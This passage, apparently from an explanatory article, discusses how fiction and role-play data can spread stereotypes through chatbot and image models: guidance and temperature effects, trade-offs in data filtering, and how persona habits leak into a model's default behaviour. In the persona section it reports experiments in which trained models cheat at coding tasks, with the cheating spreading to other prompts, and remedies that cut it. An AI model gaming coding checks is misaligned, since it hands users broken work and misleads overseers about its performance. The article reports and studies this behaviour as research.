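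Detailed tags create a privacy risk, because a record that links someone's romance chats to their gender and region is sensitive and the company may keep it for years. Storing group labels separately, with restricted access, would reduce the risk.

### Why a target rate may not come out

Making women the boss in half of the training examples may not be enough for a company that wants women to be the boss in half of its stories. Biderman and colleagues discuss the same approach for an image generator that should show women in each profession at the rate given in official US employment figures. They call matching the data to the target "insufficient" and say that no existing training method produces the desired result.

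The work they cite gives several reasons, including the exaggeration that Zhao, Wang and colleagues found in their photograph study. A later study of classifiers found such exaggeration mainly where a person's group was easier to recognise than the category the model had to predict, and linked it to overconfidence.

The settings people use after training also affect bias. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) varied these settings in image models without retraining them. One setting, guidance, controls how closely a picture follows the prompt. A model's pictures were less biased than its training data with weak guidance and few processing steps, but more biased with strong guidance. In another test, where Stable Diffusion generated portraits of lawyers, changing only the number of processing steps moved the share of men between 94.9% and 98.7%.

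Guidance works by exaggerating the difference between what the model would draw for a prompt and what it would draw for none:

guided result = result with prompt + *w* × (result with prompt − result without prompt)

If the pictures a model makes without a prompt lean female, the formula pushes its pictures of lawyers further towards men. *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales* (2026) reports that this helps explain why image models exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. In one model, reducing the female lean shrank that difference from 3.8 percentage points to 0.3. Balancing only the pictures of lawyers would not have addressed this cause.

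Temperature has a similar effect in chatbots. By the earlier formula, even if a model learned the proportions in its training data exactly, a trait would have to appear in about 57% of that data for the model to produce it in 60% of replies at a temperature of 0.7.

The prompts may also differ from the training examples. Roos and colleagues describe a study of Stable Diffusion in which much of the apparent amplification came from this mismatch. The training captions were detailed, while the test prompts were short and didn't mention gender. A character model could have the same problem if engineers balance training conversations that have long character cards but users write sparse cards.

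A company can find the right training share by experiment. In an invented example, a trope appears in 20%, 35% and 50% of the training data for three small models, and in 12%, 30% and 55% of their respective replies. For the trope to appear in 20% of replies, the company should start with about 27% in the data. The relationship may change with a larger model, a new temperature or the next round of user data. Developers routinely predict a large model's general error from smaller models, but Biderman and colleagues say that comparable theories for bias don't yet exist.

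### Whether to filter or leave the data alone

People who want strict filtering and people who want none disagree partly about which mistake is worse.

The argument against filtering is that it most affects people whose conversations the software classifies as unusual. A filter might remove a joke between gay friends because it contains a reclaimed slur, or misclassify a dialect as rude. A coder could mark a power imbalance in a scene where a carer helps a disabled user dress, even though the user wrote it to see an ordinary morning in fiction for once.

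Such errors can compound over repeated rounds of training. Suppose that 2% of chats are in a minority dialect, and a filter wrongly removes 20% of those chats but only 5% of the rest. After one round, the dialect's share falls to 1.7%. If each round's chats then reflect what the last model learned, and the filter stays the same, the share falls to about 0.4% after ten rounds, so a filter meant to remove stereotypes would also have removed most of the dialect.

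Biderman and colleagues warn that generative models can flatten or distort marginalised cultures, and that nobody can yet predict which communities this will affect. They also cite Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as apes. After years of failed attempts to correct this, the company switched off the software's recognition of primates. A character platform that banned every jealous lover would also be removing a whole subject to fix a problem, and its romances would be safer but much duller.

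The case for intervening is that the platform's ranking, sampling rules and heaviest users already influence which chats count most. If nobody corrects for this, the next model will learn what is normal from those chats. People who never open a mafia romance may then get its assumptions about men and women when they ask for a story about an office.

Both sides have a point, and much depends on whether a model can play a stereotyped character without producing more stereotypes elsewhere. If it can, a platform can keep most of the fiction in its training data and protect the default persona separately.

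### Keep role-play out of the default persona

The goblin case shows that a persona's habits don't automatically stay separate from the model's other behavior. The Nerdy persona accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but during training, mentions of the creatures grew by nearly the same proportion without them. Some of the model's replies then became training examples for later models, which strengthened the habit.

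This is direct evidence from a widely used product that training for a persona can change a model's default behavior, though goblins aren't a social stereotype and the company wrote this persona itself.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested how to prevent it. They trained small models to show a habit under one fixed instruction, then checked whether it appeared under others. One remedy was replay, which involves collecting the original model's replies without any persona and mixing them into the training data. The table shows how often each habit appeared:

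| Model and habit | Training prompt, no replay | Other prompts, no replay | Training prompt, replay | Other prompts, replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, goblins | 56.0% | 39.4% | 62.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, goblins | 60.1% | 50.5% | 64.7% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, cheating at coding | 69.0% | 69.5% | 85.1% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, cheating at coding | 87.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 25.0% |

Replay kept the habit where the researchers wanted it and removed most of it elsewhere, though a quarter of Llama's answers to other prompts still cheated. A second remedy, with similar results, adds a penalty to the training objective:

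total loss = loss on the persona's examples + difference between the old and new default replies

The difference here is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. A character platform could use either method to train on billionaire romances while keeping the default persona unchanged.

The researchers propose that habits spread because all of a model's personas share a common default. Training under a persona close to the default would change the shared part, while training under a distant one would mostly change that persona. Across 120 trained models, habits stayed more confined to the training persona when it was further from the default (correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

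When the team first trained a "Playful Mentor" persona to answer like the default, habits it learned afterwards spread more widely. The gap in cheating between its own prompt and other prompts fell from 18.5 percentage points to about zero. A company that filters its data so that all its characters sound like a polite assistant could therefore weaken the separation that keeps one character's habits from spreading. Sparse cards may also be riskier than detailed ones if they leave the model closer to its default, but the experiments didn't test cards.

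Developers may be able to estimate how much a persona will spread to unrelated topics before a full training run. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often a trained persona appeared on the topics used in training and on other topics. After a standard statistical transformation, the two rates often had a linear relationship. Its slope depended on which layers of the model the researchers trained, and training earlier layers produced more spread for unsafe personas. Developers could measure this relationship on a few small runs to predict whether a batch of role-play data is likely to affect unrelated conversations.

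Zhao, Wu and colleagues used fixed instructions, whereas a character chat builds up its context over many turns. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that emotionally charged disclosures from users reliably move a model away from its default persona, and argues that this persona is itself a blend of many character types and tropes. Someone who confides in a general assistant about a break-up might therefore encounter associations that a test of first replies would miss.

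In a coding test with reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating from 42–55% to at most 0.2%, and the model kept most of its accuracy gains. Cheating also vanished under the instruction used in training. That was welcome in the coding test, but a similar penalty on a character platform might suppress coldness that a card's author asked for. After training, engineers should check whether characters written as cold are still cold and whether blank cards produce the same replies as before.

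Replay also preserves any stereotypes the default persona has. If the original model makes the manager a man in 80% of its office stories, replaying those stories unchanged will teach the next version to do the same. The company should curate the replayed stories too, for instance by choosing equal numbers with male and female managers, and then measure what the new model writes.
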